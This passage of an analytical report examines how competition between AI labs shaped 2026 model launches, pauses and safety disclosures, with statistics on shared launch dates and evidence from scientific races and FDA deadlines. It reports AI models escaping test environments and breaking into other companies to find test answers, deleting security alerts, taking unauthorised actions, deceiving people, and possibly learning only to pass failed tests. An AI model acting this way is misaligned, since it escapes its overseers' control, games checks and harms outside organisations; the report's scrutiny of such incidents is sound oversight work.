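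The critics' reading fits the text better. A separate table in the framework covers long-range autonomy, and it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for models rated High in any category. If OpenAI had wanted the cyber safeguards to apply only to autonomous models, the extra line under cybersecurity would add little to that table. OpenAI's account of what it intended is still believable, because the risk column describes the danger in terms of autonomy, but an intention that readers cannot find in the rules is not much use to people outside the company.

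If the requirement did apply, OpenAI had not met it. For five months the company had been monitoring the models its staff used, but the system checked the models' behaviour afterwards instead of stopping it. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use.

The remaining question is whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for it. The company relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer, and on the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Other evidence points in both directions:

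| Evidence for long-range autonomy | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| CAISI saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis | The model solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios |
| OpenAI wrote that the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy" | It failed three of the 15 networks, including two that tested evasion or attacks on infrastructure |
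| In one network, it found a key in a log and used it to delete security alerts | OpenAI's internal experts judged that it lacked the ability |
| The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks of autonomous work | |

CAISI's experts worked with the model, so their striking result does not show what the model could do without direction. Irregular's result is the best evidence for OpenAI because its scenarios required the model to plan an attack and recover from mistakes.

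OpenAI treated the model's cyber ability as High because it could not rule out that level. It also could not confidently rule out long-range autonomy, because it lacked a robust test, but it treated that ability as absent. Applying the same caution to autonomy would have triggered the safeguards under either reading of the framework.

None of this shows that rivalry with Anthropic caused the problem, since OpenAI staff were already using the model before 5 February. The dispute is linked to the launch mainly because OpenAI announced its interpretation of the rule on the same day. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. That might have taken only a few days, but launching after 5 February would have left the headlines to Anthropic. No account of the launch covers whether OpenAI considered this. Nolan described the model as part of an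 effort to regain the lead in AI coding, a motive that involves customers and technical standing as well as publicity.

### What happened to the complaint

California's Attorney General did not publicly take a side. The office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing state laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty is publicly known.

The argument returned in July, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that OpenAI could no longer use its February defence, because the model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety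 experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, but did not answer specific questions about its risk thresholds.

Within six months of the dispute, models got around their restrictions during internal testing, which shows that the danger listed in the framework's risk column was real. The incident doesn't prove that the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older and weaker model.

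In August, OpenAI began to change its rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and the cyber ability of the forthcoming Astra model as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment during training. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and the new monitoring added about 20% to computing needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The February complaint produced no known ruling, but events pushed OpenAI towards the kind of stronger protection its critics had wanted.

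The Midas Project made a broader complaint in September, alleging that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, this complaint concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to comply with the law. The framework commits OpenAI to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these tiers.

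OpenAI replied that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer governance framework explained how its practices fitted the law. It had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, those ratings don't cover loss of control. In the governance framework, OpenAI says it does estimate the likelihood and severity of loss of control. It might therefore have made these assessments without publishing them. If the framework promises publication, that would be a failure to disclose the assessments, but not a failure to test the models.

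### The later clusters

OpenAI and Anthropic continued to launch models close together.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, on the 5th | GPT-5.3-Codex, on the 5th | Minutes |
| April | A new model, on the 16th | GPT-5.5, on the 23rd | One week |
| Early September | A major model | GPT-6 Astra, on the 3rd | Within the same week |
| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5, on the 22nd | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on the 22nd | Same day |
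| November | Claude Fable 5.2, on the 9th | GPT-6.2 Astra, by the 17th | Eight days at most |

Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) gives the April dates and notes that OpenAI's launch came "just one week after" Anthropic's. OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 in a week, so Anthropic's launch could have affected only the release date. There is no known earlier schedule for GPT-5.5 that would show whether it did.

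The timing of two of OpenAI's summer launches probably had more to do with safety than publicity. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a June preview that it had restricted at the US government's request. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, in the same week that Google and Meta released major models, but OpenAI had delayed work on it in August because of its cyber ability. A lab that postpones a model for safety reasons may still choose the final date with rivals in mind, but both of these launches came after a wait, so a rush to match competitors is a poor explanation for their timing.

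The launches on 22 September most closely resemble those on 5 February. But nobody has reported that either company changed its plans for 22 September, so the shared date is much weaker evidence of rivalry.

On 12 February, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, when the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had conducted further safety tests.

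A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model since the update, and that the public had therefore used it for seven days before Google documented its safety. The scores and dates fit that inference but do not prove it. If it is right, Google published its safety results late, as it had with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's update came a week after the OpenAI and Anthropic launches, but nothing in Gallagher's account shows that those launches influenced its timing.

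### Could the shared dates be chance?

Suppose two labs choose their launch days independently and at random. If one launches on *a* of *N* possible days and the other on *b*, they should share *ab*/*N* days on average. With 20 launch days each and 250 working days in a year, that is 20 × 20/250, or 1.6 shared days. Labs may avoid Fridays, holidays and other days when few people read the news. If both choose from the same 150 days, the average rises to 2.7.

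OpenAI and Anthropic launched on the same day at least twice in 2026, on 5 February and 22 September. If we count only prominent models, OpenAI had at least seven launch days by early December, for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic had at least six, for Opus 4.6, the April model, Opus 5.5 and three generations of Mythos and Fable. How surprising the overlap is depends on how many launches we count, as the table shows.

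| Launch days of the two labs | Average shared days, 250 possible days | Chance of two or more | Average shared days, 150 possible days | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 | 0.2 | 1% | 0.3 | 3% |
| 10 and 10 | 0.4 | 5% | 0.7 | 14% |
| 20 and 20 | 1.6 | 49% | 2.7 | 79% |

Two shared launch days would be unlikely by chance if we count only the short list of prominent models, but unremarkable if each lab had 20 launches. The short list is a minimum, and adding a few missing models would make the result much less striking. Including small models and new features would raise the number of launches further, though it might also reveal more shared days.

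Choosing this pair after seeing the dates is also a problem. If five labs each launched on seven of 250 possible days a year, chance would produce about two shared days among their ten pairs. The 1% is therefore not strong evidence for anyone who would have been equally impressed by Google and Meta launching together.

Launches within a week of each other are even weaker evidence of deliberate timing. If Anthropic launched on six random days in a year, the chance that at least one fell within five working days of a given OpenAI launch would be about 24%. With 20 launch days, it would be about 61%. Chance could explain both the April and the November launches.

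Four labs launching in the same week is harder to explain by chance. If each lab had launches in seven weeks out of 50, all four would coincide by chance about once in 50 years. If each had launches in 20 weeks, this would happen more than once a year. The Business Index counted only major models, so the seven-week assumption is more appropriate for early September. But the labs may not have been reacting to each other, because several might have avoided August and launched once people were back at work.

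A better test would use launch dates from a database such as Epoch AI's, with the researcher deciding which models count before looking at the dates and then including every launch that qualifies. The researcher could then shift one lab's calendar by one week, two weeks and so on, and count the shared launch days each time. Shifting by whole weeks preserves each lab's usual launch weekdays and the spacing between its launches. If the real calendar had more shared days than nearly all the shifted ones, chance would be a poor explanation. A single year allows only about 50 shifts, so several years of data would be better.

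Even a clear result would show only that the labs' dates were connected. It would not show whether one lab reacted to a rival or both had the same reason for their timing, such as the Super Bowl. Nor would it show which lab changed its date or how long either had tested. For 5 February, the reported change of 15 minutes is better evidence of competition for attention than any calculation based on launch dates.

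## Releases delayed, restricted or cancelled in 2026

Five OpenAI and Anthropic releases in 2026 were delayed, limited to selected customers, halted soon after launch or cancelled. These cases count against the idea that competition always makes labs rush. In several cases, though, a security breach or the US government had already given the company more reason not to rush, and both companies kept launching other models while they held one back.

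### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic chose to offer Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners, who could use it to find and fix flaws in their software. According to the newsletter Long Live AI, the company said a broad release would create serious cyber risk because the model was so good at finding and exploiting zero-days, which are flaws a program's makers don't yet know about.

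Everyone else waited about two months for Fable 5, a version of the next Mythos model with safeguards for public use. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 during that time, but Anthropic had launched another model a week earlier, so it was still competing for attention while holding back its strongest model. The same newsletter reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion and overtaken OpenAI's, so it could also afford to lose some sales.

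Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and US government action led to its suspension three days later. Anthropic had judged the model ready to sell, so the suspension did not reflect the lab's own caution. A launch usually gets most of its coverage in the first few days, so the suspension also came too late to change which lab got the most attention. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

### The government's request about GPT-5.6

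Twelve days after the suspension of Fable 5, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) described this request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch before it happened.

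The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. Their involvement suggests that the concern was cybersecurity, specifically what malicious users could do with a capable model. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 15 days after Altman spoke to staff.

The model had not yet caused any known incident, so the officials were worried about what it might do. Their worry looks more reasonable in hindsight, because later in July OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had broken into Hugging Face. But those models were in OpenAI's own tests at the time, so limiting which customers could use GPT-5.6 would not have prevented the breach.

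A request to only one company could also shift attention to its rivals. The effect here was probably small, because the wait was short and Anthropic had just had its own trouble with the government.

### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's pauses and launches overlapped for most of the late summer and autumn.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach and pauses some work |
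| 7 August | Finds that Astra may have Critical cyber ability |
| 18 August | Discloses a two-week pause in some training |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Suspends training of its most capable models |
| 22 September | Releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| 26 September | Announces the suspension |
| 28 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumes training |
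| By 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

The models that broke into Hugging Face also got into a second company, Modal Labs. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In its August account, OpenAI described several pauses. Immediately after the breach, it stopped running its most advanced models on any research task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed these tasks one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. On 18 August, many Astra tasks were still waiting to be moved to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and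 alignment work first, as the research most likely to find problems.

OpenAI based these decisions on an earlier breach and on preliminary tests of Astra. It released Astra just under four weeks after those tests led it to treat the model as possibly Critical. The August account didn't include the original release date, so outsiders can't work out how late the launch was.

OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outside estimates cover only a small part of that cost. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the breach. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, considered the extra monitoring a substantial burden and thought investors would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been publicly traded.

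The delay seems to have hurt OpenAI less with the public. It launched Astra in the crowded first week of September and so did not miss that round of publicity. Demand was then so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

Anthropic's response to the delay was confusing. In August it said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But on 1 September it disclosed that it had slowed some model development and testing after Claude took unauthorised actions. It had used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It had also moved about 150 product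 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features.

The two statements are compatible if Anthropic meant in August that it needed no further slowdown. But anyone comparing the companies that month would have concluded that only OpenAI had paused. Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on each firm noticing when the other stops, and here the news took weeks to come out.

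### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 26 September, OpenAI announced that it had again stopped training and testing its latest models. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The suspension lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

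OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days into the training pause, on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and four days before the public knew that anything was wrong. The model that got online was an experimental one, so the timing does not show that Sol or Luna was unsafe. The launches do show that a lab can pause training and still release models it has already finished.

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a lab will give up a launch. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the model after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said it fell short of the company's standards for alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

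In this case the test results changed the release plan, as they are supposed to. OpenAI gave up its planned date, whereas with GPT-4o it had been willing to switch models but not to move the date. GPT-6.2 Astra came out by 17 November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a new version. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, probably before OpenAI released its replacement.

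Scientists welcomed the decision but could not judge the evidence. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the underlying problem. A better score for GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests could therefore mean either that the model had improved or that it had only learned to pass them. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared releasing a model like GPT-6.1 Astra to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the public information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

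### What the companies disclosed on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if the work is not finished in January, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from improving models to safety projects.

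Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But pretraining is the first stage of building a model, and release comes months later. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, first described Anthropic as holding off the release of its next model, which is not quite what Amodei announced. Anthropic could make up some of the time in later stages, and it had launched Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so any loss of public attention will come in 2027, if at all.

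Anthropic also began a trial restriction on its own research. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it to improve future models. This gives staff time to study the model before it speeds up work on its successor, but the company can still release it to customers during the wait.

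A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which mainly proposed common limits for the industry. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them as writing that OpenAI had paused training and testing in September "at a real competitive cost". The pause had been public for two months, so only the statement about its cost was new, and Altman and Brockman gave no figure for it.

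According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that its AI agents produced more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If the pause had stopped all of those agents for 11 days, OpenAI would have lost the equivalent of more than 33 days of human research. This is a rough upper estimate, and the real loss was probably much smaller because the pause covered only the most capable models.

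Some people thought the two companies had done too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. By that standard, delays of 11 days and six weeks are negligible.

### Is restraint a form of publicity?

The two posts of 30 November resembled a same-day launch in some ways. OpenAI's appeared within hours of Anthropic's and on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. But OpenAI had been developing its proposal before that day. It had published a new safety framework on 18 November, and its chief scientist had suggested a shared measure of AI ability on 22 November, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Anthropic's essay could have influenced when OpenAI published its post, but it is unlikely to have influenced the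 content.

The companies did not win popularity, if they wanted it. InfoQ's Chinese title quotes a user who hoped that Google would crush them both. The same user had enjoyed Neon, a model released the week before. Another user told Altman that OpenAI wanted the whole industry to slow down so that its own models would look less bad. A third thought that Anthropic wanted regulations to protect it from competitors, and that OpenAI wanted a freeze before it ran out of money. These comments don't show what most people think, and the companies may have cared more about what politicians and investors thought.

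Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that warnings had led people to accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. Such accusations go back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator that Amodei helped to develop while he worked there.

In 2019, OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. Critics such as the computer scientist Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hyping the model and spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing the work. The evidence of danger was mainly fluent samples, and the most famous, a news story about talking unicorns, took ten tries to produce. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported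 no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had already built a similar model.

Anthropic had better evidence for its warning about Mythos Preview. The model had found previously unknown flaws in real software, which the software's makers could check. The UK AI Security Institute also found that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, though it succeeded in only some attempts and the network had no active defenders.

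| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Stated danger | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws |
| Evidence at the time | Samples of fluent text | Flaws in real software, tests by a government institute |
| Who had access at first | Anyone, but only to a small version | Vetted partners |
| How the restriction ended | Full release after nine months, with no strong evidence of misuse | A public version of a later model with safeguards, after about two months |

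Mythos had sceptics too. The security company AISLE found that small, freely available models could spot some of the same flaws when researchers showed them the relevant code. This suggests that Anthropic's model was less exceptional than many reports implied. But searching a whole program for a flaw is much harder than recognising one in a short extract. The Hugging Face breach three months later involved OpenAI's models, but it also showed that AI systems could break into real companies.

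A company that says its model is too dangerous to release is also telling customers that the model is powerful, so the warning can be good advertising even if it is true. Long Live AI wrote approvingly that Anthropic was showing "that restraint can also be a moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, so they have to judge a warning by what they can check.

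Independent evidence is the most useful sign. It was weak for GPT-2, fairly strong for Mythos Preview and absent for GPT-6.1 Astra, where the public had only OpenAI's statements and press reports. That absence doesn't mean OpenAI was promoting the model, because a company gains little by telling customers that its latest model deceives people, particularly when it hopes to sell them the next version within weeks.

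Another sign is what the company gives up. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on costly signals, would give more weight to a delay that loses business than to an essay about risk. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up a planned launch. Anthropic lost some sales by restricting Mythos Preview but still got the full press coverage. The six-week pretraining delay could be expensive, but nobody outside Anthropic can see its training schedule or confirm that it would otherwise have been ready in November.

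Anthropic slowed some of its work over the summer and told the public only afterwards, which is hard to explain as marketing because the slowdown couldn't bring publicity while it was secret. OpenAI likewise waited six days to announce its September pause, and the news would have been unwelcome at a product launch during that time.

A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, while a limit on all companies might help the leader stay ahead. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slower pace. The Chinese journalist 罗 (2026) made a similar point about both companies in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, but concluded that the incidents were real and the warnings were not just for show. Karpf's criticism applies less to the six-week delay, which gives Anthropic's rivals time to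 catch up whether or not they slow down too.

### Delays with other causes

Companies also delay or cancel models for reasons that have little to do with safety. Meta reportedly abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly. OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because it was short of computing power. Siddiqui reported this in the same article as Altman's discussion of a voluntary safety pause, under a subheading about a "double-pause", so a hurried reader could easily mistake the subscription pause for a safety measure too.

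A lab with a disappointing model has some reason to call it unsafe, because withholding a model for safety looks better than admitting that it performed poorly. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could remove the doubt by publishing the model's benchmark scores next to its alignment results. If the scores showed that the model was clearly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, weak performance would be an unlikely reason to shelve it.

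### What made delay possible

In the example with two labs, *c* is a lab's own losses from rushing. A public incident raises *c* because a second breach soon after the first would look much worse. OpenAI's behaviour fits this well. In February it launched GPT-5.3-Codex despite known gaps in its safeguards, and it paused on a large scale only after its models had broken into other companies.

Government pressure, by contrast, can take the decision away from the lab. It was the immediate cause of the Fable 5 suspension and the limits on GPT-5.6. But in both cases officials dealt with one company at a time. Two weeks of restricted access is also too short to show whether a lab would have accepted a longer wait while its rivals launched freely.

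GPT-6.1 Astra is the main evidence that internal rules can stop a release. No official is known to have asked OpenAI to shelve the model, and it failed the company's own standards. But OpenAI made the decision within days of its second security failure in three months, when an embarrassing release would have done the company more harm than usual. The rules probably gave its leaders a reason to shelve the model, and the security failures made them more willing to act on it. We would learn more from how OpenAI handled a model that failed the same tests when the company had no recent security failures.

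A secure lead helps a lab hold back a release but doesn't seem necessary. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview when its revenue had just passed OpenAI's, and its revised policy makes such delays depend on a significant lead. OpenAI paused twice in the second half of the year, when Karpf judged that Anthropic was beating it. Going public didn't prevent caution either. In August, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, Heath asked what would make it slow down. The company announced its six-week delay less than two weeks after the shares began trading.

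Having other models to launch may have mattered as much as any of these. Anthropic released another model nine days after it announced Mythos Preview, and Fable 5.2 three weeks before it disclosed the pretraining delay. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra six days after releasing Sol and Luna. A lab with several models can give up one launch and still get news coverage, so it loses less attention from each delay than OpenAI would have in 2022, when it had one chatbot to show.

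Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, called the summer's pauses "a good first step" in an interview with Fortune (2026). He wanted pacing that competitors could predict and verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down", and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI's second breach came less than three weeks after the interview.

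## Races and deadlines whose effects have been measured

Scientists who compete to publish first finish sooner and produce somewhat worse work. Drugs that US officials approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems more often than other drugs. These findings make it more plausible that rushing to launch weakens the safety testing of AI models, although AI labs face different pressures than scientists and drug regulators do. One experiment simulates an AI race, but its evidence is weaker than its title suggests.

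The AI cases can't settle the question because nobody can see how a launch would have gone without the rival. To learn whether Google's conference shortened the testing of GPT-4o, one would have to see OpenAI launch the same model in a year with no conference. The hurried launch of o1 is a poor comparison because o1 was a different kind of model and OpenAI was raising money at the time. Researchers in other fields can make better comparisons. They can find people who do the same work with less reason to hurry, or tell randomly chosen people to expect a competitor.

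### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by firing X-rays at protein crystals, and they compete to publish each shape first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 of these structures from a public archive called the Protein Data Bank. They measured four things:

- Potential is how often other scientists were likely to cite the structure. Hill and Stein predicted this from facts available beforehand, such as which organism the protein comes from and how many papers already discussed it. Their predictions explained about 18% of the variation in how structures ranked by citations.
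- Competition means that a second team had already submitted a matching structure when the first team's became public.
- Speed is the time between the X-ray experiment and the submission of the structure. It leaves out the time spent growing crystals, which can be the slowest step.
- Quality combines three technical scores for how detailed and accurate the structure is. A dull protein can score as well as an important one.

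The table gives their main estimates of how competition affects speed and quality.

| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-potential proteins with low-potential ones | 2.5 months less | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, minus the pattern among groups with less reason to race | Over 4 months less | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human proteins with those of other organisms | About 2 months less | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
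| Scientists who imagined a likely rival with those who imagined none | 6 months less | 3.4% lower on a checklist |

In the top row, "high" and "low" mean the 90th and 10th percentiles of potential. About 10% of high-potential structures were in a race, compared with 6% of low-potential ones. The gap in quality could also arise because important proteins might be harder to work out. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, a good guide to difficulty, the gap shrank by only about a tenth.

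A stronger test compares other scientists with structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and care less about getting credit. These groups published papers on 19% of their structures, while other scientists published on 83%. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall equally with potential in both groups. It fell more steeply among the scientists who compete for credit, and the table's second row gives the difference. On low-potential proteins, the two groups did about equally good work.

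A drop of 0.4 standard deviations would move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to about the 34th percentile. This estimate assumes that important proteins are no harder for one group than for the other. Hill and Stein consider it conservative because the genomics groups may also race a little.

The genomics groups also finished more than a year sooner on average, partly because they seldom wrote a paper. A short working period therefore doesn't always mean careless work, and the same caution applies when comparing testing times between AI labs.

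Hill and Stein also surveyed structural biologists, who were randomly assigned to imagine either a project that another team was almost certainly working on or one with almost no chance of a competitor. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. But they planned to skip few of the six precautions on the checklist, which included repeating key experiments and reviewing the computer code. They apparently thought they could work faster while keeping nearly all the checks, and AI labs make a similar argument when they say that preparation and automation let them test faster.

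Only 309 of about 3,000 biologists completed the survey, and they reported what they would do rather than what they had done. However, a version of the survey with 8,237 researchers across several sciences also found that competition shortened projects in every field.

Of the races measured here, the race to publish a scientific finding first most resembles competition for attention, because scientists gain recognition from being first even when they have nothing to sell. They seem to hurry even though the loser still gets a substantial reward. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), teams that came second received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. If attention in the example with two labs were divided in the same proportion, a lab would gain only 0.7 units by launching early, compared with 4 in the original version.

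Hill and Stein's study differs from the case of AI releases in important ways, though. They measured the quality of the finished product, which is closer to how well an AI model works than to how thoroughly a lab checked it for danger. The scientists who rush also do the checking, whereas an AI lab's executives can set a date its testers would not have chosen. Hill and Stein note that rushing lowers quality only where quality comes from steady effort rather than lucky breakthroughs. Red-teaming probably meets that condition, since each extra day gives testers another chance to find a flaw.

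Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. An AI lab, by contrast, can fix many flaws much more cheaply after a launch, so it loses less by hurrying.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration has deadlines for deciding whether to approve new drugs. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that linked approvals just before these deadlines with later safety problems. CTV News reported that one drug approved just before its deadline was the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

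The FDA challenged Carpenter's data. In a letter to the journal, he acknowledged mistakes that the agency had found but replied that the agency's records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He stood by his conclusion. In the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, reported by Fierce Healthcare, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

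Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But the numbers are so small that if corrections to the disputed records had moved just four of the 13 drugs into the other group, the rates would have been about 11% and 7%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Later research supports the main finding. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that FDA decisions piled up before deadlines and that these approvals led to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, showed that even without an official deadline, approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more harmful effects, including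 deaths, and the link was strongest for the most rushed drugs. According to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), about 20% of approvals come in the December surge, compared with about 8% per month if they were spread evenly.

Another possible explanation is that officials take longer over doubtful drugs, which would then bunch up at the deadline even if nobody rushed. The holiday surges make this less convincing as a full explanation, because drugs do not become more doubtful as a holiday approaches. But officials could still be leaving their hardest decisions until last.

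Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, responded to the original study by saying, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready." OpenAI gave Fortune much the same answer about its launch dates. The drug studies give some reason to doubt such assurances, because the FDA was free to refuse a drug, yet the drugs it approved at the last minute did worse. Carpenter told CTV News that deadlines were "kind of stand-ins for pressure" to approve, and a fixed launch date could put similar pressure on an AI lab's testers.

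The pressure to rush may well be stronger at an AI lab than at the FDA. The executives who approve an AI launch want it to succeed, while the FDA works to an official timetable and earns nothing from a drug's sales. Rushing may also prevent AI testers from collecting evidence at all, whereas hurried FDA officials have less time to study existing evidence, because drug companies finish their main trials before the review.

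A similar study of AI launches would need far more data than anyone has. Researchers would need about 140 hurried launches and 140 unhurried ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 15% versus 5%.

In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Cohen, Gurun and Li suggest that regulators could spread approvals more evenly over the year or put some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. The second idea would suit an AI lab that has run its tests but not had time to check the results, as reportedly happened with GPT-4o.

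### A simulated AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is closer to this subject than the other studies but harder to interpret. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each person ran an imaginary company that raced against one other player's company.

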